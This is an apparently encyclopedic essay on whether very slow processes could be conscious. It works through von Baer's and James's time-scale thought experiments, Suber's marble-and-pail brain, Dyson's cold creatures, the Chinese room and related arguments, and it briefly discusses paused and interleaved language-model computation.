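# Slow minds: whether very slow processes could be conscious, and how timescale affects our recognition of minds

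## The question and the terms it needs

A slow mind is a hypothetical conscious system that takes hours, years or millennia to do mental work that a human brain finishes in a fraction of a second. Proposed examples range from a very slow computer simulation of a brain to forests, nations and planets, but nobody has shown that any of them is conscious. In 1860 the Baltic German naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer worked out how nature would look to people if they lived a thousand or a million times faster or slower. Philosophers have since used the same thought experiment to ask whether speed matters to having a mind.

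In this debate, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a definition taken from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. Consciousness differs from intelligence, since a machine might solve hard problems without experiencing anything, and from wakefulness, since people have experiences in dreams.

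Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states cause one another, not on what the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Neurons can play that role, and perhaps silicon can too. Campero and colleagues discuss a narrower version, computational functionalism, on which a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious. Anyone who holds either view has a reason to take slow minds seriously. If only the pattern of causes matters, slowing it down seems to leave everything important in place, unless speed is part of the pattern.

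### Steps and seconds

The standard model of computation is the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. A simple Turing machine can add one stroke to a row of strokes. The head starts at the left end of the row. If it reads a stroke, it moves one square to the right; if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. On a row of three strokes, this takes four steps. Those steps might take four nanoseconds on a chip, or four centuries if an order of monks performed one every hundred years. The computation and its result would be the same in both cases, because the rules specify what the machine does next but not how long each step takes.

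According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, classical computationalists describe mental activity as the manipulation of symbols based on their formal properties, and suppose that different physical systems can realise the same formal description. Such descriptions leave out physical details, including duration, which is part of what makes them useful.

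A theory of consciousness built on an abstract model of computation needs a separate assumption about how long each step takes. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) describes a Conscious Turing Machine, in which unconscious processors enter items in a knockout competition. The winning item becomes the machine's conscious content and is then broadcast. With ten million processors and two items per match, the competition takes about 23 ticks of the machine's clock, and the broadcast takes one more. If a tick lasts 100 milliseconds, the whole process takes about 2.4 seconds, which the paper compares with the time people take to become aware of decisions they have already made unconsciously. But this similarity depends on the assumed length of a tick. If a tick lasted a year, the same steps would happen in the same order over about 24 years.

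Campero and colleagues list physical time among the challenges to computational functionalism, and quote questions from their co-author Derek Shiller. If someone pauses a computation midway through an experience for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch across the gap, or does the subject feel nothing during it? If each tick of a computer's clock takes a millennium, so that the machine is motionless for centuries at a time, do its experiences come and go?

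One reply is to treat timing as part of the computation, as engineers do for systems that must meet deadlines, where a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. Campero and colleagues think this enriches functionalism rather than defeating it. They also mention a limiting case, an algorithm written out along a wall, which preserves the order of the steps while nothing runs. They think the wall differs in an important way from a working computer, and most people would agree. That suggests that order alone is not enough for a mind, but it leaves open how fast the computation has to run.

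### Von Baer's fast and slow people

Von Baer presented his thought experiment in a speech for the opening of the Russian Entomological Society in October 1860. He estimated that a person takes about a sixth of a second on average, and at least a tenth, to become aware of a sense impression. He reasoned that, since mental life consists in awareness of change, a second holds six to ten moments of life. Other animals might have more or fewer. A rabbit's pulse beats twice as fast as a human's and a cow's about half as fast, and he took this as a sign that rabbits experience considerably more in an hour than cattle do.

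He then shortened human life from 80 years, or 29,200 days, to a thousandth of that, and sped up pulse and perception by the same factor. These people are old at 29 days. They can watch a passing bullet move. They see the moon wax and wane once and conclude that it has gone for good, and they doubt their ancestors' reports of snow, much as von Baer's audience doubted ice ages.

Another thousandfold compression leaves a life of 40 to 42 minutes. A philosopher among these people, born at six on a summer evening, notices that the sun keeps sinking and the air keeps cooling, and predicts the end of the world within a generation or two. He never sees grass or flowers change. Animals move too slowly for him to see their motion, though he might infer it, as we infer the motion of the stars. Von Baer said the whole organic world, apart from other humans, would seem lifeless to the philosopher.

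If life were instead slowed to a thousandth of its normal speed, a person would live 80,000 years, and a year would seem to last eight and three-quarter hours. Plants would visibly grow, but mushrooms would appear fully formed, too fast for the eye to see them rise. Day would seem to last a minute and night half a minute, and the sun would draw a fiery tail across the sky. At a millionth of normal speed, each perception would take almost two days, so a year would contain only 189 of them. The sun would look like a glowing arc, night would be at most a flicker, and winter would last ten of the person's heartbeats.

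Von Baer wanted to show that nature seems permanent to people because they measure time on a short scale, and that a longer scale would bring them nearer the truth, which is constant development. His speech can't show that slow minds are possible, because he assumed that his compressed people keep their full inner life and that his stretched people have perceptions too. His calculation only shows how the world would look to such minds if they existed.

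He also kept nature at its normal speed, so his case differs from uniform slowing, in which every part of a process and its inputs slow by the same factor. A person slowed along with her surroundings would see ordinary days and nights.

Thirty years later the American psychologist William James retold all this for a different purpose in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined a being that distinguishes 10,000 events in a second "instead of barely 10", and another that receives a thousandth of the normal number of sensations. His retelling is a bit loose, because winters and summers pass like quarters of an hour for his slow being, while von Baer's figures make a season last more than two hours. A season would pass in a quarter of an hour only if perception were slowed nearly 9,000 times. James himself claimed that creatures may differ enormously both in how much time they take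 in at once and in how finely they divide it. He thought it rash to deny that such cases, apart from the superhuman lifespans, exist somewhere in the animal kingdom.

### The specious present and felt duration

James called the stretch of time a creature takes in at once the specious present, a term he borrowed from E. R. Clay. A person experiences this short stretch as now. A listener hears the notes of a bar of music as belonging to the present, although the first note has stopped by the time the last one sounds. James drew his figures from Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig. Wundt found that people could grasp twelve sounds as one group when the sounds came 0.3 to 0.5 seconds apart, which makes 3.6 to 6 seconds. His pupil Dietze found that people could grasp up to forty strokes if they heard them in sub-groups, and from this James calculated a maximum of about 12 seconds. The divisions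 within that span can be very fine. Sigmund Exner could hear two clicks as separate when they came only about a five-hundredth of a second apart.

James's explanation of the specious present matters for slow minds. He thought the feeling of duration comes from the overlap of brain processes at different stages of fading. A man created a moment ago, with the right half-faded processes already in his brain, would feel that he had existed for a little while. On this account, a system that lost the overlap might lose the feeling of duration.

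Felt duration is how long an experience seems to its subject, rather than how long it lasts by the clock. James discussed reports that under hashish a sentence seems endless and a short street seems to go on forever. He suggested that the mind might then note ten stages where it normally notes one, while the traces of each stage fade ten times as fast. The specious present would feel as long as usual but cover a tenth of the clock time. In extreme fatigue, he thought, the traces fade quickly without any finer division, and the felt present shrinks. These were conjectures about states he could not measure, but they show that clock speed alone need not determine felt duration, because other changes that accompany the change in speed also matter.

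A conscious moment, which is shorter than the specious present, is the shortest stretch of clock time over which a system binds its contents into one experience. Its length is the integration window. Measured windows vary, but 0.1 seconds is a convenient round figure and was von Baer's lower limit for a perception. The table shows how much clock time a conscious moment and a specious present would take at three degrees of slowing. Its last column assumes that felt duration slows by the same factor as the process.

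| Slowing | Conscious moment of 0.1 seconds | Specious present of 12 seconds | How long a calendar year would feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds | 1 year |
| A thousandfold | 100 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | about 8¾ hours |
| A millionfold | about 28 hours | about 139 days | about 32 seconds |
| A billionfold | about 3.2 years | about 380 years | about 0.03 seconds |

If a mind were slowed a billionfold, someone who watched it for her whole eighty-year life would see about twenty-five of its conscious moments go by, or two and a half seconds of the mind's own time.

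### What to ask, and about which systems

Whether a slow process can be conscious is a separate question from whether anybody living at human speed could recognise that it is, and the two can have different answers. Von Baer's philosopher, whose whole life lasts forty minutes, looks at a field of cattle and sees nothing alive. He is wrong, but his mistake has no bearing on what the cattle feel. People who find it absurd that something as still as a tree might have experiences may be right, but its stillness is weak evidence, because a tree would look just as still to them even if it were conscious.

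The moral question of how much a slow experience would matter arises only if such experiences are possible. The answer depends largely on whether we count felt duration or clock time. If felt duration scales with the speed of the process, a century of pain by the clock would feel like about 53 minutes to a mind slowed a millionfold. Someone deciding whether to spend money on relieving that pain needs to know which figure to use.

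The phrase "slow mind" also covers systems that have little in common. A uniformly slowed copy of a fast mind keeps the order, overlap and relative timing of everything in the original. Lowering the clock speed of an ordinary computer produces such a copy only when the process is described tick by tick. The transistors still switch as quickly as before and then sit idle for a long gap until the next tick, as in Shiller's motionless machine.

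A serialised copy carries out one after another the processes that the original ran at the same time. Imagine a single clerk who updates a brain neuron by neuron in a ledger. If he spends as long on each of roughly 86 billion neurons as the neuron itself would, a tenth of a second of brain activity will take him about 270 years. His final figures can match the brain's exactly, but Campero and colleagues point out that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions without being able to use the same methods. Someone who thinks that only the results matter can accept the clerk's ledger as a mind. Someone who follows James on overlap has grounds to refuse, because the ledger stores a value for every process but only one process is ever under way at a time. That objection does not apply to a uniformly slowed copy, which keeps all the overlaps.

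Other systems, such as forests, nations and the wider natural world, are slow by nature. The American philosopher Josiah Royce supposed that the natural world might have a mental life at a tempo very different from the human one. None of these systems is a slowed copy of a faster one. The most persuasive argument that a slowed copy would be conscious is that everyone agrees the original brain is conscious, and it is hard to see what slowing could have taken away. That argument doesn't apply to a forest, so anyone who believes a forest is conscious needs separate evidence that it has the right organisation.

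Some objections to a slowed human mind also carry over poorly to other slow systems. Von Baer's slowest people cannot tell day from night, and a critic might say that a mind so out of step with its surroundings could not perceive or act in them. This is a problem for a slowed human in a normal-speed world, but much less of one for a forest, whose droughts and seasons last for months, or for a copy whose inputs slow down along with it.

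## Thought experiments in which the same process runs more slowly

The philosopher Peter Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, imagined rebuilding a brain out of pails and marbles. Each pail stands in for a neuron, and a person carrying a marble from one pail to another stands in for a pulse between neurons. The pails can be light years apart, and the carriers can walk. At five kilometres an hour, walking one light year takes about 216 million years. If a signal in a real brain takes about a millisecond to pass between neurons, a conscious moment of 0.1 seconds allows about a hundred such steps in a row. With the pails one light year apart, those steps would take about 22 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

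Suber saw that the pails might accidentally leave out something essential, so he offered a second version in which someone slows the electricity and chemistry in an actual brain, or even time itself. This version is more useful because it changes only the speed. A person who denies that the pails could be conscious may be objecting to the pails rather than to their slowness. Some theories, for example, tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, and on those theories the pails and marbles would not be conscious at any speed.

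### The engine, the bulb and the program

Suber then imagined a knob that slows the brain's signals, and asked what would happen to the mind as someone turned it down. The mind might run more and more roughly and then cut out, like an engine. It might dim steadily, like a light bulb. Or it might be like software, which does the same work on a slow processor as on a fast one. He thought it might even be possible to build some minds that shut down below a certain speed and others that fade. He also asked whether the cut-off, if there is one, is a constant of nature or depends on something physical, such as the distance between the parts.

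He gave a physical example in which speed clearly matters. Air pressure is a property of many molecules together rather than of any single one, just as a mind might be a property of many neurons together. If someone cools a balloon, the molecules inside slow down and the balloon shrinks.

Speed appears to matter in the balloon, engine and bulb examples because something else in each one stays at its old speed. The balloon shrinks because the air outside still pushes just as hard. If the molecules outside slowed by the same factor, and the rubber's springiness weakened to match, the balloon would keep its size. An engine stalls at low revs partly because gas leaks past the pistons and heat escapes through the cylinder walls at the usual rate. A bulb that gives out a thousandth as many particles of light per second looks dim to us, but an eye slowed a thousandfold would collect as many per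 blink as a normal eye does from a normal bulb.

A knob that slowed only the brain's signals would probably stall the brain for the same reason. A typical neuron in the cortex fires when enough inputs arrive within roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds, before their charge leaks away. If the inputs came a thousand times more slowly but the charge leaked at the same rate, they would never add up, and the neuron would stop firing. So Suber's engine is a good model of a brain in which only some processes slow, but not of one in which everything, including the leak, slows equally.

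### The argument from uniform slowing

Suber's software model is the natural one for anybody who accepts the following argument.

1. Whether a system is conscious depends only on its organisation: which of its states cause which others, in what order and with what overlap.
2. Uniform slowing leaves a system's organisation as it was.
3. An ordinary waking human brain is conscious.
4. Therefore a uniformly slowed copy of that brain is conscious too, however slowly it runs.

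The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anybody disputes the third. Whether the other two are true depends on what we count as organisation. If a brain's organisation includes durations in seconds, such as one event following another after five milliseconds, then slowing the brain changes its organisation and the second premise is false. If we leave seconds out, the second premise is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether the first is true. Both premises must use the same meaning of organisation for the argument to work. The disagreement is about whether seconds matter, as opposed to order, overlap and the ratios between durations.

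The second premise also raises a practical worry, since it is hard to slow everything by the same factor. Cooling a brain, for instance, slows some of its processes more than others. An online comment on *Welfare and felt duration*, a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, said that relativity may be the only physically possible way for a brain to run through the same events at a different speed. Relativity does slow everything by the same factor. If an astronaut passes the Earth at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, people on Earth will calculate that her neurons, heart and watch all run at a tenth of their normal rate, but nobody expects her to lose consciousness.

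The astronaut's case shows that being slow by someone else's clock does not rule out consciousness. But her neurons run at their usual rate by her own watch, whereas Suber's pails are slow even by a watch lying beside them. So anyone who believes consciousness requires a minimum speed can accept the astronaut's case and say that the speed must be measured by a clock that travels with the system.

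The best reason to accept the first premise is that the parts of a brain respond only to one another and to their inputs. A neuron can fire early or late only relative to some other process, such as the leaking of charge. When everything slows together, the relative timing stays the same, so every part does what it would have done anyway. If clock speed still made a difference to consciousness, that difference would never affect anything the system did.

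It would be strange if slowing a process down were enough to remove consciousness, but it is not impossible, because some properties do depend on rate. An electric heater whose physical changes all happen a hundred times more slowly keeps its organisation but gives out far less heat per second. People who think consciousness is like arithmetic, which gives the same result at any speed, will expect it to survive slowing, while people who think it is like heat will not. The argument gives neither group a reason to change its view.

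Ramezani (2014), in *Causal Event Networks*, defended a minimum speed for consciousness in detail. He proposed that a conscious process stays conscious when it is sped up, but not when every part of it is slowed far enough. He realised that a loss of synchrony could not explain this, because uniform slowing keeps everything in step. He therefore based the limit on something that slowing does change, the density of computation, meaning how closely in time the steps along a causal chain follow one another. On his account, a conscious moment has a maximum number of sequential steps and a minimum density. Dividing the maximum number of steps by the minimum density gives the longest possible moment. With invented figures of 100 steps and 50 steps a second, no conscious moment could last longer than two seconds.

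Ramezani imagined running a thinking machine at normal speed, slowing it almost to a standstill, and then running it normally again. He thought the near-standstill would amount to turning the machine off and on, producing two separate stretches of consciousness. He also thought that if someone repeated the experiment, running the middle part faster each time, the two stretches would at some point join up. He took the density at that point to be a universal constant.

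But someone who accepts the argument from uniform slowing won't agree that the stretches were ever separate, since the machine passed through all the states in between. Ramezani presented his claims as postulates and acknowledged that others were possible, so the experiment illustrates his view but doesn't support it. He also remarked that it is hard to imagine a moment of change, such as the flow of water, lasting an hour. That is true of a moment that feels an hour long, but a slowed observer watching slowed water would experience an ordinary splash while an hour passed on our clock.

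His claim that speeding up does no harm also makes the minimum speed for consciousness harder to place. By his postulates, a human brain sped up a million times would be conscious. An ordinary human brain is a copy of that brain slowed a millionfold, and we know that ordinary brains are conscious, so slowing a brain a millionfold does not always end its consciousness. If there is a speed below which consciousness fails, we need some reason to think it lies just below ours and not a trillion times lower.

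Speed might also determine where one mind stops and another starts. Suber recalled hearing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggest something like this. Neurons in my brain can pass information to neurons in yours through speech and behaviour, but much more slowly than they pass it to each other. Perhaps that difference in speed makes us two people. If so, slowing one brain a thousandfold while everyone around it kept talking at the normal rate could blur its boundary, because its neurons would exchange signals about as slowly as people exchange remarks. Slowing all the brains and the conversation together would not blur it, because their relative speeds would stay the same.

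### Whether the subject would notice

Suber asked why we never notice the gaps between neural signals. Part of the answer could be that billions of neurons work at the same time and cover each other's gaps. But he came to suspect that the question was confused. Our noticing consists of those signals, so we can't notice the gaps between them, just as a fingertip can't feel the empty space inside its own atoms. If that is right, the length of the gaps makes no difference, and in a note he added in 2000 he concluded that a mind slowed by the knob could be "just as sharp, only slower".

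He is right that the subject wouldn't notice. To detect that she had slowed down, she would need to compare herself with something that hadn't, such as a clock in a room where time ran normally. If her own clock and the light reaching her eyes slow by the same factor as she does, she will still count sixty ticks to the minute.

It doesn't follow that her experience is unchanged. Suppose the original brain, asked about the sky, says that it looks bright blue. The slowed copy passes through the same states in the same order, so it will say the same thing, although at a millionth of normal speed, three seconds of speech will take about five weeks. We can predict what it will say from the description of the case, without deciding whether the copy experiences anything. It would still say that the sky looked bright if its experience had faded almost to nothing, so we can't use its report to determine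 whether Suber's bulb has dimmed.

An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers gives some reason to doubt that experience would dim as the process slowed. He imagined replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, without changing its organisation. If experience faded along the way, then at some stage a person who reasoned normally would sincerely describe vivid colours while experiencing only faint ones. Chalmers found that hard to believe. The same difficulty arises if someone gradually turns down a knob that controls the speed of the process.

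People can be mistaken about their own experience, as when some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But their injury accounts for the mistake, and a uniformly slowed brain has no such injury. Campero and colleagues also describe an objection to the silicon case from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that what neurons do depends so closely on their chemistry that no chip could take over a neuron's role. This is a problem for Suber's pails but not for his other version, which keeps the chemistry and only slows it down. Chalmers's argument therefore makes fading experience seem unlikely in the slowed brain, but it relies on our finding it incredible that someone with an uninjured brain could be so mistaken about their own experience, and we might be wrong about that.

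### Speed zero

If consciousness survives at any speed, does it also survive at a speed of zero? Suber's example was an intelligent program on a disk in a drawer. Is the program intelligent while it lies there, only while it runs, or only while it runs fast enough?

The argument from uniform slowing doesn't imply that a program stored on a disk is conscious. However slowly a process runs, it eventually gets from each state to the next, but a program that isn't running has no states causing other states, so it lacks the organisation that the first premise requires. A claim can hold at every speed above zero without holding at zero, just as 1, ½, ¼ and so on are all greater than zero although they approach it.

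Suber wondered whether there could be sentience at a single instant, as there is velocity at a single instant, and noted that mathematicians used the idea of instantaneous velocity for centuries before they understood it. The comparison counts against the disk being sentient. A car has a velocity at noon because of where it is just before and after noon. A mind might similarly have an experience at noon because of what happens around that time, but nothing is happening on the disk in the drawer around noon.

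Counting the disk as a mind raises a further problem, because its contents are a long string of binary digits, which can be read as one very large number. Suber argued that if the digits alone were enough, some large numbers would be as intelligent as people. In 2000 he corrected this, noting that digits amount to a program only under a rule for reading them, and that numbers don't come with such rules. In a blog post, Antognini uses a similar point to attack the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. In a hot iron bar, the tiny magnet in each atom flips up and down at random. With enough freedom to decide which flips count as ones and which as zeros, an observer could find a code under which the bar had just executed any program, including a conscious one.

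The usual reply is that a real computer must also be able to handle inputs it didn't receive. A calculator that shows nine for three times three would have shown twelve for three times four. The iron bar fails this test because the code that fits one run would not fit another. But a paused computer passes it, since it would carry on correctly if somebody pressed the button. To explain why a paused computer should lack experience, we therefore need the further claim that consciousness depends on what a system is doing as well as on what it could do. Campero and colleagues mention anaesthesia in this connection. Anaesthetics presumably work by preventing activity that would otherwise have happened, not by changing what already idle neurons might have done.

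### A thousand-year pause

Derek Shiller asks about a computation that someone pauses for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. This case is harder than the disk because the computation runs before and after the pause. There are at least three possible answers. The experience might last through the pause, so that a motionless machine has a feeling for a millennium. In that case a disk could be conscious too, at least if somebody later runs it. Alternatively, nothing might be felt during the pause and the experience might resume where it left off, or the pause might destroy the experience.

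Most people will prefer the second answer, and it works well enough if the pause falls between two conscious moments. If it falls partway through one, we have to decide whether a single conscious moment can contain a thousand-year pause. Saying yes means accepting that the parts of one experience can be centuries apart, while anyone who says no has to specify how long a pause is too long.

Suber proposed a possible test in which someone switches an intelligent machine off and on at regular intervals, asks whether it noticed anything unusual, and repeats this with longer and longer gaps. He doubted that the test made sense, and its result is predictable. If the machine restarts in exactly the state in which it stopped, and has no clock to consult, it will answer as though there had been no gap. People usually know they have been asleep because they wake up groggy or see that it's light outside,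 but this machine would have no such clues.

Shiller's other machine has a clock that ticks once every thousand years. Suppose it simulates a brain, and each tick advances the simulation by a tenth of a millisecond. A conscious moment of 0.1 seconds then takes 1,000 ticks, or a million years. If each tick involves a nanosecond of electrical switching, the machine is active for one microsecond of that time. Intuitively, any experience it has must flicker on and off.

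Yet an ordinary computer also sits idle between ticks, a billion times a second or more. If waiting interrupts experience, a simulated mind on an ordinary computer would be interrupted too, only more often and more briefly. A critic who rejects the slow machine but accepts the fast one would need to say how long a wait can be before it interrupts experience. It would be more consistent to reject both on the ground that a brain is never idle, since ions leak across a neuron's membrane and chemicals diffuse even between pulses. That objection would apply to clocked machines at any speed, but not to a uniformly slowed brain, whose ions would still be drifting.

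### Computers that really do slow down and stop

Much of this already happens to computers. Processors lower their clock speed to save power, and operating systems pause one program to give another a turn. An engineer can save the complete state of a running system, store it for a year and then resume it. Programs that depend on the outside world may go wrong, for example if a website has logged the user out in the meantime, but a program that only calculates will give the same result as it would have without the interruption.

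A chatbot based on a large language model produces its reply a fragment of text at a time, then stops, and no computation takes place for that conversation until the user writes again. In the meantime, the system keeps the text and sometimes some intermediate results. Given the same settings and random choices, the model will write the same next reply from the same text whether the user returns after ten seconds or ten months, unless the text includes a date or time.

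The work on a single reply is also broken up. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that the clusters of chips that run these models often interweave the computations for many chats. Nobody has shown that such a computation is conscious even when it runs without interruption, but Shiller asks what we should say if it were. One answer is that many minds can exist interwoven in the same cluster, and the other is that the cluster can hold at most one. He finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

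Interweaving and pausing are designed to leave a computer's output unchanged, so the output can't settle whether a slowed or paused computer is conscious. Some theories of consciousness also imply that output is the wrong thing to examine. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Three small circuits, each with three on-off units, count to eight in the same way and give the same signal at the end, but their wiring differs. According to the theory, one circuit is highly integrated, another is less integrated, and the third splits into two separate systems. A test for consciousness in a slowed or paused computer would therefore have to examine what happens inside it, and people would first have to agree on what to look for.

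### Dyson's cold creatures

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson used the idea of a slowed mind to work out whether life could last forever. An ever-expanding universe keeps cooling, and the energy a civilisation can collect may be limited. Dyson wondered whether living things could make a finite supply last by becoming colder and slower. He first had to assume that consciousness depends on structure rather than a particular kind of matter, since flesh and blood need warmth.

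Dyson called his assumption about speed the biological scaling hypothesis. It concerns a creature copied quantum state by quantum state, but with its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy that determines how it changes over time, multiplied by a factor λ. The temperature of its surroundings is multiplied by the same factor. Dyson assumed that the copy would be alive and would have the same subjective life as the original, with all its vital functions running at λ times the original speed. If λ were one hundredth, the copy would live a hundred times more slowly.

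The hypothesis gives a formula for felt time, which the physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, write as

u(t) = f ∫₀ᵗ T(t′) dt′

Here T is the creature's temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and u is the number of conscious moments it has had by time t. The constant f is about 1/300 per kelvin per second. Dyson chose it so that a human at roughly 300 K has one moment per second. A one-second moment is ten times as long as the figure of 0.1 seconds, but the choice doesn't affect comparisons between creatures. At a constant temperature, the formula reduces to u = f × T × t, so a creature at 3 K has one moment every 100 seconds.

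As a creature gets colder, its power needs fall faster than its speed. The power it needs is proportional to the square of its temperature, because each moment uses less energy in the cold and the moments also come less often. Dyson assumed a figure of 200 watts for a human being.

| | Creature at 300 K | Creature at 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time per moment | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| Moments in a calendar year | about 31.6 million | about 316,000 |
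| How long the year feels | 1 year | about 3.7 days |
| Power needed | 200 watts | 0.02 watts |
| Energy per moment | 200 joules | 2 joules |

The 3 K creature gets a hundred times as many moments out of every joule as a human does. It would have to be a different kind of creature, because a human at that temperature would be frozen solid. Dyson's law describes a series of creatures, each built for its own temperature. He pointed out that it doesn't describe a particular snake as it cools, because a snake's metabolism falls off exponentially and not in proportion to temperature. In the 3 K creature, every energy in the body, including those that hold its molecules together, would have to be a hundredth of ours. Dyson admitted that he didn't know what could serve as muscle, nerve or brain in such a body.

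Physics supports one half of the hypothesis. In the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum systems change, the rate of change is proportional to the Hamiltonian. Multiplying the Hamiltonian by one hundredth gives the same sequence of states at a hundredth of the speed. This slowing is exactly uniform, so the second premise of the argument is at least consistent with quantum mechanics. The other half of the hypothesis, that the slow creature's life would feel the same, doesn't follow from any equation. Dyson said that no experiment could currently test his hypothesis.

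*The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past* treats his scaling law as one form of rescaling time on the relationist view that time is nothing more than the relations between events. On this view, the cold creature is slow only compared with other things. Someone like Ramezani, who wants to set a minimum speed for minds, would then have to say which other things a mind must keep up with, and why a faster but unconnected process elsewhere should matter to it.

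Krauss and Starkman accepted the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument but disputed the conclusion that life could go on forever. Dyson had already found one obstacle. A creature produces waste heat in proportion to the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate is proportional to the cube, so below some temperature it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. His solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking for a while and then shutting down to cool off, with longer and longer rests as the universe ages. This assumes that the pauses do not harm the mind. If the creature's temperature falls at a suitable rate, its total felt time grows without limit while its total energy use stays finite. On one such schedule, felt time doubles whenever the age of the universe increases 16-fold.

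Krauss and Starkman disputed Dyson's proposal that a civilisation could think forever by slowing down and hibernating. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, as observations suggest, then space has a minimum temperature, and nothing can keep cooling forever. A hibernating creature also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Finally, a finite system has only a finite number of states, so it can't keep having new thoughts forever without erasing old memories, and erasing them produces heat. They concluded that any civilisation's total stream of consciousness must be finite, although it could continue for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

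None of this counts against slow experience, since a creature can live slowly without living forever. But the heat problem does limit how slowly a creature can run without resting. Krauss and Starkman's version of the limit, with Dyson's figure for human complexity and about as many electrons as a human body contains, gives a minimum temperature of around 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ K. At that temperature, one of Dyson's moments would take about two trillion years. So "however slowly it runs" is an exaggeration for physical creatures, but the limit is too remote to affect the cases philosophers argue about.

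### Why slow things seem mindless

In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules, and most readers agree that nothing in the room understands the language. Many people find slow minds absurd, and Suber suspected that much of the example's appeal came from its slowness. If speed makes no difference to understanding, then by slowing the process Searle changed an irrelevant detail in the way most likely to mislead us.

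Our own minds make us poor judges of whether a slow process could be conscious. Suber observed that if we read a novel at one word a year, we would lose the story. This shows that human memory needs words to arrive faster than that. A reader whose memory faded proportionally more slowly might follow the plot well. When we try to imagine being the pails, we tend to picture ourselves waiting millions of years for a marble, which seems like no experience at all or a very boring one.

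Intuitions also depend on how the case is described. Mogensen reports in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience* that many people he talked to felt that running a simulated person on slower hardware would not affect how good or bad that person's life was. Many of the same people would probably hesitate if the simulation ran on marbles and pails. If they do, they should ask whether the speed or the marbles bother them.

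Such thought experiments are most useful for separating speed from material, from missing parallelism and from mismatched surroundings, so that people have to say which of these they object to. Someone who believes that only organisation matters, and that absolute speed is not part of it, has to accept that slow minds are possible. Suber listed an anthill, a swamp, the postal service and the circulation of money among the things that would then become candidates. He did not think that many of them would be minds. Files of random bits almost never even run as programs, and he considered it stupendously improbable that a natural system would fall into the right pattern by chance.

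Thought experiments can't show whether consciousness requires a minimum speed. Whoever describes the case stipulates that the slowed brain will behave and speak as before, so we learn nothing from what it does. In real experiments, some processes slow more than others, which can change what the subject says and does.

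## Arguments that the right speed is part of having a mind

John Searle meant his Chinese room to show that following a program isn't enough for understanding, but Suber suspected that much of its persuasiveness comes from the room's slowness. A small language model, with a billion adjustable numbers, needs roughly two billion arithmetic operations to produce a single fragment of a word. If the man in the room ran this model by hand, doing one operation a second without sleeping, each fragment would take him about 63 years.

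The room also does everything in sequence. The philosopher Ned Block instead imagined the people of China acting together as a brain, each with a two-way radio and a simple job like a neuron's, to control an artificial body. He doubted that such a nation would have experiences of its own. If each person took a second to receive a signal and pass it on, where a neuron takes about a millisecond, the nation would run about a thousand times more slowly than a brain, but its people would all work at once, as neurons do.

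Campero and colleagues point out that it is unclear what Block's case shows. It may show that nothing engineered to compute can be conscious, or only that the parts must work within certain limits of spacing and timing. We can't tell which from the case, because the nation differs from a brain in several ways at once. It is slower, spread over a continent, and made up of people with minds of their own.

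### The luminous room

In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle with a parody. They imagined someone who doubts James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He moves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the doubter concludes that such waves can't be enough for light.

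He is wrong because he waved the magnet far too slowly. Green light oscillates about 550 trillion times a second. A magnet waved once a second produces waves 300,000 kilometres long, which are far too long and too weak for anybody to see. The Churchlands thought a man shuffling symbols might mislead us in the same way. If so, our failure to find understanding in the room would be little evidence about the same kind of process at a brain's speed and scale.

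Searle replied, in the same issue of *Scientific American*, that the comparison fails. Physics explains how electromagnetic waves produce everything we know about light. Formal symbols, he argued, have no physical powers beyond making a running program take its next step, so shuffling them faster would add nothing. If he is right, the room lacks understanding because it only runs a program, not because it is slow, and his argument gives us no reason to think that a slowed brain would stop having a mind.

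The parody can also support the possibility of slow minds. The waved magnet does give off waves of the same kind as light, and the room looks dark only because human eyes can't detect them. A slow mind might likewise exist without anyone at human speed being able to recognise it. One objection is that the slow waves can't do most of what light does. They can't power a leaf, for instance, because the energy in each particle of light is proportional to the light's frequency. But this objection pairs slow light with a leaf whose chemistry still runs at its usual rate. If Freeman Dyson's scaling law applied to everything, the energies that hold the leaf's molecules together would shrink by the same factor as the energy of the light, and slow light could power a slow leaf.

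### Keeping up with the world

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argued that a mind needs speed because an intelligent creature has to work out what is happening around it quickly enough to fend for itself. He considered a creature with a flat, two-dimensional brain, in which no wire can pass over another, so signals have to take turns at the crossings. Such a brain could in principle be as richly connected as ours, but it would be slower, perhaps too slow to keep the creature alive. Dennett made much the same point about computers that do one thing at a time.

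Dennett suggested that only a living brain might be able to run the right program fast enough. If each neuron uses the molecules inside it to compute, a chip would have to simulate all those molecules and might fall behind. He admitted that this was speculative. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron could not exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread through the cell too slowly.

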